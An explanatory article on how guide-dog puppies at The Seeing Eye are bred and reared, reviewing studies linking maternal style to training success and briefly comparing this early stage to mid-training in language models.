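# Maternal care and early rearing in guide dogs, and whether AI training has a comparable stage

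## What happens to a guide dog between breeding and formal training?

Guide dogs lead people who are blind or visually impaired around obstacles, up to kerbs and across streets, and a good one will refuse a command that would take the pair into traffic. Many of the organisations that supply guide dogs breed their own puppies. The oldest in the United States is The Seeing Eye, which Morris Frank and Dorothy Harrison Eustis incorporated in 1929. It has its headquarters in Morristown and a breeding station in Chester, both in New Jersey. The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026) reports about 500 puppies a year, about 70 resident breeding dogs, and up to 230 people a year who receive a dog.

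These puppies begin formal guide training when they are more than a year old, and it takes roughly four months. Before then, a mother nurses each puppy, kennel staff handle it, and a volunteer family takes it to the shops, but nobody teaches it to guide. Whether these months help determine which dogs qualify is disputed. Several of the relevant studies used dogs from this school, so its procedure deserves some detail.

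### Five periods of growth

Newborn puppies cannot see or hear, and they need the dam (the mother) to lick them even to urinate. Their eyes and ears open in the third week. Researchers divide a dog's first year into periods based on changes like these, partly because the same experience may affect a dog more in one period than in another, but they disagree on the boundaries. The table uses the ages from Chastant (2026), *Developmental programming in dogs*, a review of how early life affects later health and behaviour. It labels Chastant's "late socialization" as the juvenile period, an older name that Serpell and Duffy (2016) take from Scott and Fuller in *Aspects of Juvenile and Adolescent Environment Predict Aggression and Fear*.

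| Period | Age | Where a Seeing Eye puppy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Neonatal | Birth to 2 weeks | Whelping pool, with the dam |
| Transitional | 2 to 3 weeks | Whelping pool, with the dam |
| Socialization | 3 to about 12 weeks | Breeding station until week 7 or 8, then a volunteer's home |
| Juvenile | 12 weeks to about 6 months | Volunteer's home |
| Adolescent | 6 months to about a year | Volunteer's home |

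During the socialization period, puppies most readily accept people, other dogs and new surroundings. It is unclear exactly when this period ends. Chastant puts the end at about 12 weeks but also describes exposure to varied surroundings as critical from 4 to 14 weeks. With either end point, the puppy changes homes in the middle of the period, so two quite different sets of people look after it. The end of adolescence is even less definite. Serpell and Duffy extend it to one or two years of age, depending on the breed and the individual, and by that definition many guide dogs start formal training as adolescents.

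### Parents, pool and weaning

The school alone decides which dogs breed. The dams that Bray, Sammel and colleagues (2017) studied in *Characterizing Early Maternal Style in a Population of Guide Dogs* had all grown up with volunteer families and done two months of guide training before staff chose them for the colony based on their health, behaviour and genetic diversity. Since the early 1980s the school has also used estimated breeding values, which are statistical predictions of what a dog will pass on, calculated from its pedigree and records of measured traits. Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits*, tried to improve these predictions using DNA from 844 of the school's Labradors. Behavioural traits were harder to predict than some health traits, especially dental ones, but were more strongly associated with success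 in training. A dam chosen partly for her temperament gives her litter both her genes and her mothering.

About a week before the birth, staff move the pregnant dog from the pen she shares with one or two other dogs to her own pen. The new pen has a hard plastic paddling pool, six feet across and a foot high, with towels on the floor. The puppies, about seven in an average litter, stay in the pool for three weeks, and the mother climbs in and out as she likes.

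Veterinary technicians attend the birth, and staff and volunteers then weigh the puppies every day, stroke them, pick them up and handle their feet. *Stage 1* (2024), The Seeing Eye's booklet on the first seven weeks, lists what they check, including whether the dam cleans and feeds her puppies enough. If a litter is too large for her (the booklet's example is eleven), staff give some of the puppies to another dam who has recently had a smaller litter. The school controls the temperature, light and litter size, and the dam determines most of the rest, including how long she lies with the puppies, how much she licks them and how hard they must work to reach a nipple. Some of the school's dams are hyper-vigilant and others relaxed, a kind of difference that researchers call maternal style.

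When the puppies are three weeks old, staff replace the pool with crates. A week later the puppies begin going outside through a flap door, usually after watching the dam do it, and visiting a playroom each day without her. The playroom has stairs, artificial turf and replicas of kerbs and train stations. The Seeing Eye's *Guide Dogs* also describes recordings of thunderstorms, sirens and crying babies, and staff who wear odd hats and glasses to get the puppies used to strange-looking people.

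In the study by Bray and colleagues, the puppies finished weaning at five weeks, earlier than the six to eight weeks Chastant gives as typical for dogs in general, and the dam then went back to the breeding wing. For their last two or three weeks in Chester, the puppies therefore have littermates and human handlers but no mother, and the staff control nearly everything they encounter.

### A year in a volunteer's home

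At seven or eight weeks the puppy travels by car to its puppy raiser, a volunteer household that keeps it for about a year. The family takes charge of the puppy day to day, under the school's supervision. According to The Seeing Eye's *Stage 2* (2024), would-be raisers must attend a local club for several months before getting a puppy. The school pays the vet, contributes to the cost of food and employs six coordinators, each responsible for seven or eight clubs. It asks raisers to teach with praise instead of treats and to take the puppy almost everywhere, including shops, traffic, trains, parades and places of worship, but it leaves escalators to professional trainers. From six months, a puppy can earn a Seeing Eye vest if its raiser shows in a public place that it follows commands and behaves well.

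Within these rules, the homes vary a good deal. Some raisers live in cities and others in the country. About a third are raising a puppy for the first time, while one family has raised more than 200. Some have other dogs, teenagers, or both. Serpell and Duffy made use of this variation in a study of 978 young dogs from one unnamed American guide dog organisation. They pointed out that puppies within any one organisation have much the same upbringing until seven to nine weeks, then go to very different households. The household is therefore a natural place to look for the cause of later differences between the dogs.

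However, raisers at The Seeing Eye may express a preference for a puppy's sex, breed or colour, so differences between homes may partly reflect differences between the puppies placed in them. The school also sometimes moves a puppy with problems to another family in the hope that it will do better there, so the home on a dog's record may not be the one where the problems began.

### The return to the school

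Before a dog returns to The Seeing Eye, its raiser must keep it away from other Seeing Eye puppies for 14 days and write a final report that the dog's instructor will read, according to the school's *Returning to TSE*. Most dogs return at 13 to 16 months, some as late as 19. From then on, the school again controls where the dog sleeps, whom it meets and what it does all day.

For about a month before formal training, according to The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024), vets examine the dogs and x-ray their hips, while kennel staff watch how each dog copes with the move from a family home to a building full of other dogs. Failure to settle is a warning sign. The vets neuter every dog except those the school may want to breed from.

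An instructor then takes on a "string" of about six to ten dogs and trains them for roughly four months. The first week covers basic obedience and introduces the harness. In the second week the dogs start on quiet parts of Morristown, and over the following weeks they move on to busier streets and harder junctions. Around the sixth week the instructor walks a route blindfolded, because a sighted trainer can give a dog cues without meaning to. In the later weeks the dogs work on buses, in department stores and on the New York subway. Finally, the handler trains with the dog for 25 days, or 18 if they have had a Seeing Eye dog before.

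A dog that reaches this stage becomes a guide, joins the breeding colony, is released for health reasons, or is released for behaviour. Serpell and Duffy use the same four outcomes as their categories. The school offers a released dog to its raiser first. Dogs the raiser doesn't take go to detection, search-and-rescue or therapy work, or to the public through a waiting list of at least a year.

### How many dogs succeed

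In *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success* (2017), Bray and colleagues, who also followed dogs at The Seeing Eye, report that about 70% of dogs that enter training succeed. Bray, Otto and colleagues give a lower figure in *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (2021): professional programmes ultimately release an estimated 50 to 70% of assistance dogs, so 30 to 50% succeed.

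The two numbers come from different populations. Assistance dogs include hearing dogs and service dogs as well as guides, and some organisations buy their dogs or take them from shelters, where the release rate can reach 80%. Organisations that breed their own dogs report their best results with those dogs.

The Seeing Eye's 2026 sheet reports that about 60% of the dogs that return for training succeed, counting breeders as successes. The Seeing Eye's *Stage 5* (2024) claims that 60% of all dogs *born* at the school go on to guide someone. That is hard to reconcile with the newer sheet, since 60% of 500 births would be 300 new partnerships a year and the school makes at most 230. It is safer to conclude that 60% to 70% of returning dogs succeed. Part of the gap between those two figures may come from dogs that fail their medical in the first month back, before they meet an instructor, but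 neither source confirms this.

Sources also disagree about why dogs are released. *Stage 5* describes removal for behaviour (fear of thunder, squirrel-chasing, suspicion of strangers) as rare, whereas the 2021 review reports that working dogs in general fail largely for behavioural reasons. If that is true of guide dogs, early rearing could influence many of the releases.

Late failure is also expensive. The Seeing Eye estimates that one partnership costs $65,000, and programmes often discover that a dog is unsuitable only when it is a year or two old. Anything in the first months that reliably raised or predicted a dog's chance of success would save money and spare some dogs a pointless move.

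### Odds ratios and the C-BARQ

Studies of these dogs usually report their findings as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. Suppose 100 puppies grow up in town and 80 of them qualify, while 100 grow up in the country and 50 qualify. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for the town puppies and 50 to 50, or 1, for the country puppies, so the odds ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The town puppies are only 1.6 times as likely to qualify (80% against 50%), so an odds ratio can make a difference seem larger than it is. If the outcome is release instead of success, the same puppies give a ratio of 0.25, the inverse of 4. Published ratios come with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the study has not ruled out chance.

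Such studies often measure what happens to the dog in the programme, but they can also use its score on the C-BARQ, a validated questionnaire in which the person who lives with a dog rates how often or how severely it shows common problem behaviours. The raisers in Serpell and Duffy's sample filled it in when the dogs were about 6 and 12 months old. Serpell and Duffy used nine of its scales, four for aggression and five for fear and anxiety. The scale for stranger-directed fear has four questions on how the dog reacts when unfamiliar people approach it directly, and the one for non-social fear covers loud noises, traffic and unfamiliar objects. Most of these young dogs scored at or near zero, so Serpell and Duffy recorded only whether a dog showed any sign of the behaviour on each scale.

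Duffy and Serpell's study of 7,696 guide and service dogs, cited by Bray, Otto and colleagues, found that 27 of 36 C-BARQ traits were associated with whether a dog qualified or was released. But each rating is the opinion of the person who raised the dog. An experienced raiser may interpret the same growl differently from a beginner, and a raiser who remembers a frightening incident may look harder for signs of fear.

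### The stage in AI training that looks similar

Language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, are also trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Mid-training is a later, shorter stage of text prediction on data that the developers have chosen. In post-training, the final stage, supervised fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning shape the model's behaviour and teach it to act as an assistant. Mid-training is thus in roughly the same position as mothering and the raiser's home in a guide dog's life, after the stage that supplies most of the raw ability and before the one that teaches the job. This shared position proves little by itself, but the comparison becomes interesting if, in both dogs and models, the middle stage changes what later training achieves and the same experience would not have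 worked as well at another time.

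## Does a mother's style predict whether her puppies become guide dogs?

The Seeing Eye was more likely to release the puppies of its most attentive mothers from guide dog training. Research on rats would suggest the opposite, since rat mothers that often lick and groom their pups and nurse them with an arched back tend to raise pups that are less fearful and better at solving mazes.

The evidence comes from one group of litters born at the school's breeding station between February and August 2014. Emily Bray, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, led both papers about them. In the first, Bray and colleagues developed a way to score a dam's mothering. In the second, *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, they tested whether those scores predicted which puppies became guide dogs.

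### Three weeks of film

Twenty-three dams gave birth during the study, but Bray's team excluded two, one because she had a single puppy and the other because she spent long periods away from her litter before weaning. The remaining 21 dams (nine German Shepherds, eight Labradors and four Golden Retrievers) had 138 puppies, and the team analysed the mothering of these 21. Some press accounts, including the University of Arizona's *Successful guide dogs have 'tough love' moms, study finds* (2017), give the number of dams as 23, which includes the two excluded.

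The team filmed each dam on three days a week for the first three weeks after the birth, with two ten-minute sessions in the morning and two in the afternoon. They filmed only when the dam and all her puppies were in the pen, no person was with them and the dam was not eating. This produced 6,890 minutes of video, an average of 328 minutes per dam, which is about 1% of the three weeks and all in daytime. Filming ended two weeks before the dams left their puppies.

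Four observers then timed seven behaviours from the film. To check their agreement, all four coded the same 15 sessions, and their timings matched almost perfectly (the agreement statistic, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every behaviour). Two of the behaviours were the time the dam spent in the whelping pool and the time she spent there looking out towards the rest of the building. Two more were contact, meaning that she lay touching at least one puppy, and licking, which included grooming and sniffing.

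The last three are nursing postures. In lateral nursing the dam lies on her side or back with her nipples exposed, in ventral nursing she lies on her stomach, and in vertical nursing she sits or stands. Earlier studies of dogs had treated nursing as a single behaviour. Bray's team separated the postures partly because dams visibly differed in which they used, and partly because in rats only the arched-back posture had been consistently associated with good outcomes.

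### Seconds per puppy

Litters in the study ranged from two puppies to ten, and a dam with more puppies has less time for each. The researchers therefore divided five of the seven timings (all except time in the pool and looking out) by litter size. Without the division, two dams who each spent 120 seconds licking would look equally attentive, even if one had two puppies (60 seconds each) and the other had eight (15 seconds each).

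Dividing a dam's time by the size of her litter works well for licking, because she can lick only one puppy at a time, but less well for nursing. If a dam nurses eight puppies at once for ten minutes, she scores 75 seconds per puppy, while a dam who nurses two puppies for the same time scores 300, even if every puppy fed for the full ten minutes. The nursing and contact scores may therefore understate the care that each puppy in a large litter received.

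The observers also could not tell the puppies apart on film, so they scored each litter as a whole. The study does not show whether one puppy received more maternal care than its littermates.

### Turning seven timings into one score

If a researcher measures the height, arm length and shoe size of a hundred people, the three measurements will largely rise and fall together, so a single number for "body size" can summarize most of the information in them. Principal component analysis finds such a number by combining the measurements into a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the sum accounts for as much of the variation between individuals as possible. This sum is the first principal component. The method can add more components if a lot of variation remains, but two separate statistical checks indicated that one was enough for the dams. Bray and colleagues called it *Maternal behavior*.

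Each of the seven timings has a loading, which is its correlation with the component. Squaring a loading gives the share of that behaviour's variation that the component accounts for. Contact had the highest loading, 0.90, so the component accounts for 81% of the variation in contact. Vertical nursing had a loading of 0.54, so the component accounts for only 29% of its variation. The seven squared loadings average 0.54, so the researchers reported that the component explained 54% of the total variation. The other 46% is variation between dams that a single score leaves out.

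All seven loadings were positive. Dams with high scores spent more time in the pool, touched and licked their puppies more, and nursed them more in every posture. They also looked out of the pool more, which seems odd for a measure of attentiveness but may be partly because observers recorded looking out only while a dam was in the pool. Nursing and contact also required her to be with the puppies, so much of what the component measures is presence, which varied widely among the dams. In the Functional Breeding Podcast episode *Emily Bray, PhD*, Bray recalled that the dam who was in the pool most was there for about 90% of the filmed time and the one who was there least for about 20%, with a typical figure of around 55%.

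The score would mean little if a dam's mothering changed from week to week. The table gives the loadings and a measure of how closely the dams' rankings matched from one week to the next, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Behaviour | Loading on *Maternal behavior* | Rank agreement, weeks 1 and 2 | Rank agreement, weeks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact per puppy | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
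| Lateral nursing per puppy | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Looking out of the pool | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Time in pool | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Licking per puppy | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Ventral nursing per puppy | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Vertical nursing per puppy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Bray and colleagues describe the rankings as stable with few exceptions, but only eight of the fourteen agreements in the table are statistically significant at the 5% level. That may be because each comparison included only 18 or 19 dams. The combined score was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between weeks 1 and 2 and 0.89 between weeks 2 and 3. Higher figures are expected for the combined score, because summing seven measures smooths out chance variation in each one, and because the researchers used a different type of correlation for it that usually gives larger values. Still, a dam who was attentive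 in the first week was very probably attentive in the third. The study followed each dam through only one litter, so it could not show whether she would be equally attentive with her next.

### Which dams scored high

Breed, litter size and experience each made a difference to the score when the researchers considered them together. Labradors scored 0.56 points higher than German Shepherds. Each additional puppy lowered the score by 0.32, and each previous litter lowered it by 0.16. Litters in the study ranged from two puppies to ten, and over that range the effect of litter size is about 2.6 points, more than four times the gap between the breeds. Part of that effect must come from dividing the timings by litter size. Neither the season of birth nor the ratio of males to females mattered. Three of the 21 dams delivered by caesarean section, and Bray found all three were average or above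 average on every dimension of mothering, though she treats this as an anecdote.

These links could confound the results. If one breed mothers more intensely and also qualifies less often for an unrelated reason, mothering will seem to predict failure when breed is responsible. Bray's team therefore kept breed, litter size and number of litters as possible confounders in their later models. They also argued that the score captured something beyond these three facts about a dam, because including it improved a model's prediction of how much contact she had with each puppy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because contact is one of the seven measurements that make up the score and has the highest loading.

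Two further tests used information from outside the seven timings. In the first, a familiar person (nearly always Bray) entered the pen once a week while the dam was nursing and spent three minutes there, standing, then sitting, then hiding her face. The researchers measured how much of that time the dam stayed in the pool. Dams with high *Maternal behavior* scores stayed with their puppies longer in the second week, but there was no significant relationship in the first or third. In the first week only 4 of 17 dams left the pool at all, so there was hardly any variation to explain, but that does not account for the third-week result.

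The other test concerned cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress. On two nights in each of the first two weeks, the team swabbed the dam's mouth for saliva, carried half of her litter out of sight for five minutes, and took saliva again 20 and 40 minutes after removing the puppies. High-scoring dams tended to have more cortisol before the separation, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Their cortisol also tended to rise more after the separation in the first week (again p = 0.06), but not in the second. On the podcast, Bray presented the link between intense mothering and stress as established, but the paper's results support a more tentative claim.

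### What became of the puppies

The outcome study followed 98 of the 138 puppies the researchers had filmed from birth to adulthood. Puppies that left the programme early could not take the tests given to dogs when they returned to the school at 14 to 17 months, so the 40 missing puppies may not be a random sample.

Accounts differ slightly on how the researchers classified the dogs. The University of Arizona's press release describes two outcomes, graduating as a working guide or being released. According to dvm360's *Helicopter Parenting and Guide Dog Training Success* (2017), the dogs were classified as guides, breeders or released by the time they were two and a half. Breeders should be counted separately from released dogs, because grouping them would mix some of the best dogs with those that could not do the work.

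Puppies whose mothers showed high overall levels of maternal behaviour were more likely to be released from the training programme. Puppies whose mothers nursed in a posture that made them work for milk were more likely to succeed than those whose mothers made it easy. James Serpell of the University of Pennsylvania's veterinary school, one of Bray's advisers, said in Penn Current's *Helicopter mothers may hinder guide dogs’ success* that more casual mothers produce more successful dogs.

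With 98 dogs, it is hard to establish how much more successful the puppies of casual dams were. Suppose, for illustration, that the group matched the school's usual success rate of about 70%, so that roughly 29 dogs failed, and that half the puppies had attentive dams and half had casual ones. If 19 of the 49 puppies with attentive dams failed, against 10 of the 49 with casual dams, the failure rates would be 39% and 20%, a difference any guide-dog school would care about. The odds ratio for failure would be about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to about 6. So even when the failure rate nearly doubles, a study of this size can only just distinguish the effect from chance, and it cannot distinguish a modest effect from a huge one. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

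The illustration understates the uncertainty because it treats the 98 puppies as independent cases, when they came from 21 dams and littermates shared a single maternal score. Littermates also shared their parents' genes, which could produce the same pattern even if mothering had no effect.

### Nursing posture

The posture result has drawn more attention than the overall score because it suggests something specific that a dam does for her puppies. Vertical nursing loads positively on *Maternal behavior*, so a dam who does a lot of it gets a higher score. Higher scores are associated with release, but vertical nursing itself is associated with success. The two results are compatible because the component accounts for only 29% of the variation in vertical nursing, but together they mean that "less mothering is better" is too simple a description. A dam who often stands to nurse is spending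 time on her litter in a way that, on this evidence, does the puppies no harm and perhaps some good.

Ventral nursing is harder to interpret because sources disagree about whether it makes feeding difficult for puppies. In the first paper, Bray and colleagues defined it as nursing in which the dam's nipples "were not easily exposed to the puppies," and grouped it with vertical nursing as more laborious for puppies than lateral nursing. But when the outcome study appeared, Robert Seyfarth, who co-wrote it, told the University of Arizona's press office that a dam lying on her stomach gives her puppies basically free access to milk, while one who stands makes them work. *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* (Guardini et al., 2017) also describes ventral nursing as the low-effort style associated with failure and vertical nursing as the high-effort style associated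 with success.

If ventral nursing is hard for puppies, as the first paper says, then one laborious posture went with success and another with failure, so effort cannot explain the difference. If it is easy, effort could still be the explanation, but the original definition was wrong. Film of individual puppies trying to feed would settle the question, but the observers could not tell the puppies apart. Ventral nursing was also the least consistent of the seven behaviours in the table above. A dam's rank for it in the second week predicted almost nothing about her rank in the third (0.03), so it is doubtful whether ventral nursing describes a dam's style at all. Vertical nursing was one of the most consistent, with agreements of 0.46 and 0.62, so the evidence for a real difference between dams is much stronger.

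### The same dogs at 14 to 17 months

When the dogs returned from their volunteer families, the researchers gave them a series of short tests. In one, a dog had to carry out several steps in the right order to reach a treat. Others measured how the dog reacted to being left alone in an empty room, to an umbrella opening, and to an unfamiliar mechanical cat.

Dogs that the school later released were slower to solve the multistep problem and more inclined to perseverate, or keep trying a solution that had already failed. They were also quicker to bark or whine at an unfamiliar object, which Bray and her co-authors interpret as a sign of anxiety. These traits would plausibly be handicaps for a guide dog, which has to find another way when roadworks block its usual route and stay quiet around strange objects in places like train stations.

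These tests don't clearly separate intelligence from temperament. In Bray's dissertation, *A Longitudinal Study Of Maternal Style, Young Adult Temperament And Cognition* (2018), sorting the tests in advance into "cognitive" and "temperament" groups worked poorly, and letting the data determine the groups worked better. On the podcast, Bray gave the example of a cautious dog that touches the puzzle, gets frightened and stops trying. Such a dog would do badly on a problem-solving test largely because of its fear.

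Maternal style was also related to the dogs' test results. Dogs with highly attentive mothers were more active when left alone, vocalised sooner at the novel object, took longer to solve the multistep problem and perseverated more. A fairly natural interpretation is that intense mothering makes young dogs anxious and inflexible, and that these traits cause them to fail guide dog training.

If mothering affected success only through the traits that these tests measure, a dam's style should make no difference among dogs with the same test results. But Bray found that maternal style and the young-adult tests were each associated with the outcome even when she controlled for the other. There are at least two possible explanations. Mothering may influence something relevant to guiding that the tests missed, such as how well a dog copes with months of kennel life. Or the tests may measure anxiety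 and flexibility imperfectly because they last only a few minutes, so adjusting for the scores does not fully adjust for the traits. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

According to dvm360, the researchers compared predictions based on maternal style, on the young-adult tests and on both, and the models that used the young-adult tests did best. This is a little disappointing for schools that want to choose dogs early, because those tests come when a dog is over a year old and its volunteer family has already raised it. Maternal style can be measured in the first three weeks, but only by filming every litter and timing the behaviour by hand.

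### Why might less attention help?

Bray and Seyfarth suggest that puppies need small difficulties to overcome. A puppy whose mother stands up to nurse has to stretch for the nipple and hold on, and a puppy whose mother climbs out of the pool has to manage without her for a while. Puppies that succeed may learn to stay calm and keep trying when something is hard, as guide dogs often have to do. Guardini and colleagues describe this as moderate early stress, which might improve a dog's ability to regulate its arousal. There is some support in monkeys, where one research group found that short separations from the mother early in life benefited the young, even though long ones are harmful.

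None of this was tested in the dogs, and Seyfarth introduced the idea with the words "a hypothesis might be." The researchers observed the dams without intervening, so they could not show that making puppies work for milk has any effect. The uncertainty over ventral nursing also makes it harder to tell which dams were setting the challenges. If small challenges build good guide dogs, large litters should produce more of them, as long as the puppies are equally healthy, because puppies in large litters have to compete for nipples and each get less of their mother's attention. This would be easy to check in the school's records.

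A rival explanation is that the study covered only part of the range of mothering. Staff at The Seeing Eye give extra food to any puppy that is not gaining weight, so no puppy in the study was neglected. Bray thinks all 21 dams were adequate mothers and that the relationship between mothering and success may be an upside-down U, with too little and too much both harmful. Laboratory rats would then show the rising side of the curve, because nobody steps in when a mother neglects her pups, and guide dogs would show the falling side. This would explain why the rat and guide dog results seem to conflict.

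Jessica Hekman, who interviewed Bray for the podcast, suggested that the dogs might all be on that side because generations of selection for guide work may have produced unusually devoted mothers. As she pointed out herself, the wide variation in the dams' behaviour counts against this explanation, since some were in the pool for a fifth of the filmed time and others for nine-tenths of it. Another objection is that, according to Bray and colleagues, the school had selected its dogs far more strongly for friendliness to people than for mothering. Neither objection applies to Bray's explanation, which needs only the staff's safety net. GBH's *Coddled puppies make poor guide dogs, study suggests* (2017) reports that Clive Wynne, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, thought the effect might be special to guide-dog populations. Studies of other dogs have produced conflicting results.

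The dams' stress may also have caused the harm. If attentive dams really have more cortisol, their puppies may be reacting to an anxious mother, or even to cortisol in her milk, and the time she spends in the pool would be a symptom of her anxiety. Hekman proposed repeating the study with experienced dams only, since first-time mothers scored higher on *Maternal behavior* and might also be more stressed. Nobody had analysed the milk, and the cortisol results are too weak to support this explanation on their own.

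The right changes at a breeding station depend on which explanation is correct. If small challenges matter, staff could give puppies more of them, whatever the dam is like. If the dam's anxiety is the cause, choosing calmer dams or making the whelping wing quieter would be better. And if puppies do best with a moderate amount of mothering, a school that bred for less attentive dams could go too far, which Bray has warned against.

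Canine Companions, an American organisation that trains assistance dogs and that Bray later joined, planned a larger study that could help separate some of these possibilities. Slides from the International Working Dog Breeding Association (IWDBA, 2019) describe a design with 60 dams and 240 puppies, four from each litter. As at The Seeing Eye, researchers would film the dams for the first three weeks. They would also test the dams' temperament and problem-solving and measure their hormones before pregnancy, to see whether an anxious dog becomes an attentive mother or whether raising a litter makes her anxious. Some litters would grow up in volunteers' homes and others in a centre staffed around the clock.

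## Why do studies of mothering in other dogs point different ways?

Attentive mothers at The Seeing Eye raised more of the puppies that later failed, but most research on other dogs has linked attentive mothering to traits that people want, such as curiosity and an interest in strangers. In Italian pet litters, however, puppies with attentive mothers showed more distress. Part of the disagreement comes from treating different outcomes as the same. The rest may come from the puppies' surroundings, from how much care is normal in each population, or from chance, since the studies that filmed mothers covered between 8 and 22 litters each.

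### Military dogs in Sweden

The Swedish Armed Forces breed their own German Shepherds, and only about 30% of them qualify for military or police work. Most of the others fail because their temperament is unsuitable. *Levels of maternal care in dogs affect adult offspring temperament* (Foyer, Wilsson and Jensen, 2016) examined whether maternal care in the first three weeks of life was part of the reason.

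They filmed 22 dams and their 94 puppies at the army's kennel. On four days spread evenly over the three weeks, they recorded every second hour, day and night, for a total of 48 hours per dam, nearly nine times as much as at The Seeing Eye. They timed how long each dam spent in the whelping box, lying against a puppy, nursing and licking, and counted how often she sniffed or nudged a puppy. As in the guide-dog study, they divided most of the figures by litter size and combined them into a single score. This score accounted for 80% of the variation between dams, compared with 54% for the guide dogs.

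When the dogs were 15 to 18 months old, they returned from their foster homes for the test the army uses to choose its dogs. It has 12 parts, including friendly contact with people, loud noises and dummies that appear suddenly. A test leader rated 25 aspects of each dog's behaviour from 1 to 5, and the researchers summarised most of the ratings as confidence, physical engagement, social engagement and aggression.

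Litters that had received more care scored higher on physical engagement, social engagement and, most clearly, aggression. They did not score higher on confidence (p = 0.23), which covers how far a dog flees from a sudden sight and how long the fright lasts. Foyer and colleagues had predicted more confident dogs, but their study does not support the idea that attentive mothers raise less fearful ones.

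The Swedish researchers measured how much care a dam gave and how her offspring scored on a set of tests. They did not measure how anxious she was or report which dogs the army accepted. Their study therefore does not directly test GBH's 2017 report that earlier studies of military and other dogs had found the opposite of the guide-dog result, with more anxious mothers producing more successful offspring.

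The social engagement result is also hard to interpret. Friendliness and acceptance of handling both have a loading of −0.86 on that component, so a high score would mean a *less* sociable dog unless the researchers reversed the sign or the test leader gave friendlier dogs lower marks. Foyer and colleagues mention neither. Season of birth also mattered, with litters born between July and September scoring highest on all three traits, but there were only three such litters. Small litters received more care per puppy, and Foyer and colleagues caution that the same genes might lead a dam to have small litters, be attentive and produce puppies of a certain temperament.

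### The same tests in a kennel and in family homes

A team at the University of Pisa made a cleaner comparison by using one method on two very different groups of puppies. Guardini, Mariti and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of morning maternal care on the behavioural responses*, began with 54 puppies from eight Beagle litters at a professional breeding centre, where the puppies met only a few caregivers.

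Every morning for three weeks, the researchers filmed the first 15 minutes after each dam returned from a short walk. They marked the puppies with coloured ribbons and small shaved patches of fur so that, unlike the Swedish and American teams, they could give each puppy its own care score. The score combined contact, nursing, licking of the body and licking of the genital area.

At two months each puppy took two tests. In the arena test it spent five minutes in an unfamiliar enclosure with four toys and a woman it didn't know, who sat on a stool and ignored it. In the isolation test it spent three minutes alone in a small pen. Beagles that had received more care explored the pen more (a correlation of 0.55) and scratched or jumped at the fence less (−0.51). They also whined less and took longer to yelp, though these correlations were weaker. Care made no detectable difference to behavior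 in the arena test.

*Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* describes how the team then repeated the procedure with 72 puppies from 12 litters in the homes of Italian breeders. They expected the isolation test to give the same result as before, but it did not. Home-reared puppies with attentive mothers howled more when alone, stood more and lay down less. In the arena they yawned and whined more, stayed near the fence, explored and played less, and paid more attention to the stranger.

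Guardini's team interpreted this as attachment. On their account, a puppy with an attentive mother bonds more strongly with her, misses her more when she is gone, and seeks comfort from whoever is there. That would make the distress a sign of a good relationship. It would also help a puppy about to move in with a human family. But the evidence for distress is inconsistent. Yawning, which the team counted as a sign of stress, rose with maternal care in the arena and fell with it in the isolation pen.

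The combined score for maternal care also reflected different behaviours in the homes. Licking of the body contributed almost nothing to it (a loading of −0.05), so a high-scoring dam was mainly one that lay with her puppies and nursed them. In rats, licking is one of the behaviours that matter most. A study that measures mostly contact may therefore give a different result from one that measures mostly licking, even if both results are labelled maternal care.

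### What owners remember

Tiira and Lohi surveyed the owners of more than 3,200 family dogs in Finland for *Early Life Experiences and Exercise Associate with Canine Anxieties* (2015). Later versions of their questionnaire, which drew 1,878 answers, asked how well the dog's mother had cared for her puppies. The options ranged from extremely good care to a mother who ignored her litter, so that people had to bottle-feed the puppies or find another dam.

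Fearful dogs had received poorer care by this measure, and maternal care was more strongly associated with fear than any other factor in the model, including early socialization. But the link disappeared when Tiira and Lohi compared fearful dogs that had no noise sensitivity or separation anxiety with dogs that had no anxieties. It was strong for dogs with all three problems. They suggest that mothering matters most when several anxieties occur together.

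Another possibility is that the answers reflect the owners' views of their dogs. Some owners had asked the breeder about the mother, while others relied on what they saw when they visited the litter. An owner whose dog is afraid of people, thunder and being left alone has more reason to suspect a bad start in life. When 15 owners answered the question twice, their answers agreed well (a correlation of 0.82), but they could have been wrong both times.

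### The results side by side

More recent work has extended the evidence to commercial kennels. *Gestational enrichment of commercial breeding dams (Canis familiaris) influences offspring behaviour* (2025) is mainly about pregnancy. In that experiment, enriching the mother's life before the birth made her daughters more confident with a new object and her sons less confident. Baqueiro-Espinosa, Donnelly and McEvoy describe a treatment of this kind in *The links between positive human interaction and maternal behaviour and welfare*. In the last four weeks of pregnancy, 13 dams had extra friendly contact with people while 13 others kept to the normal routine. The 2025 experiment also measured mothering, and puppies that received more care explored more and were friendlier to a person.

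| Dogs | Measure of care | Age at test | What went with more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dogs at The Seeing Eye, 21 litters (Bray and colleagues) | About 5.5 hours of daytime film per dam | 14–17 months | More releases, more activity when alone, slower problem-solving |
| Swedish military dogs, 22 litters (Foyer and colleagues) | 48 hours of film per dam, day and night | 15–18 months | More physical and social engagement, more aggression, no change in confidence |
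| Beagles in a breeding centre, 8 litters (Guardini and colleagues) | About 5 hours of morning film per dam | 2 months | More exploration and less yelping when alone, no link when a stranger was present |
| Pet litters in homes, 12 litters (*Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs*) | About 5 hours of morning film per dam | 2 months | More howling when alone, more whining and less play with a stranger present, more interest in the stranger |
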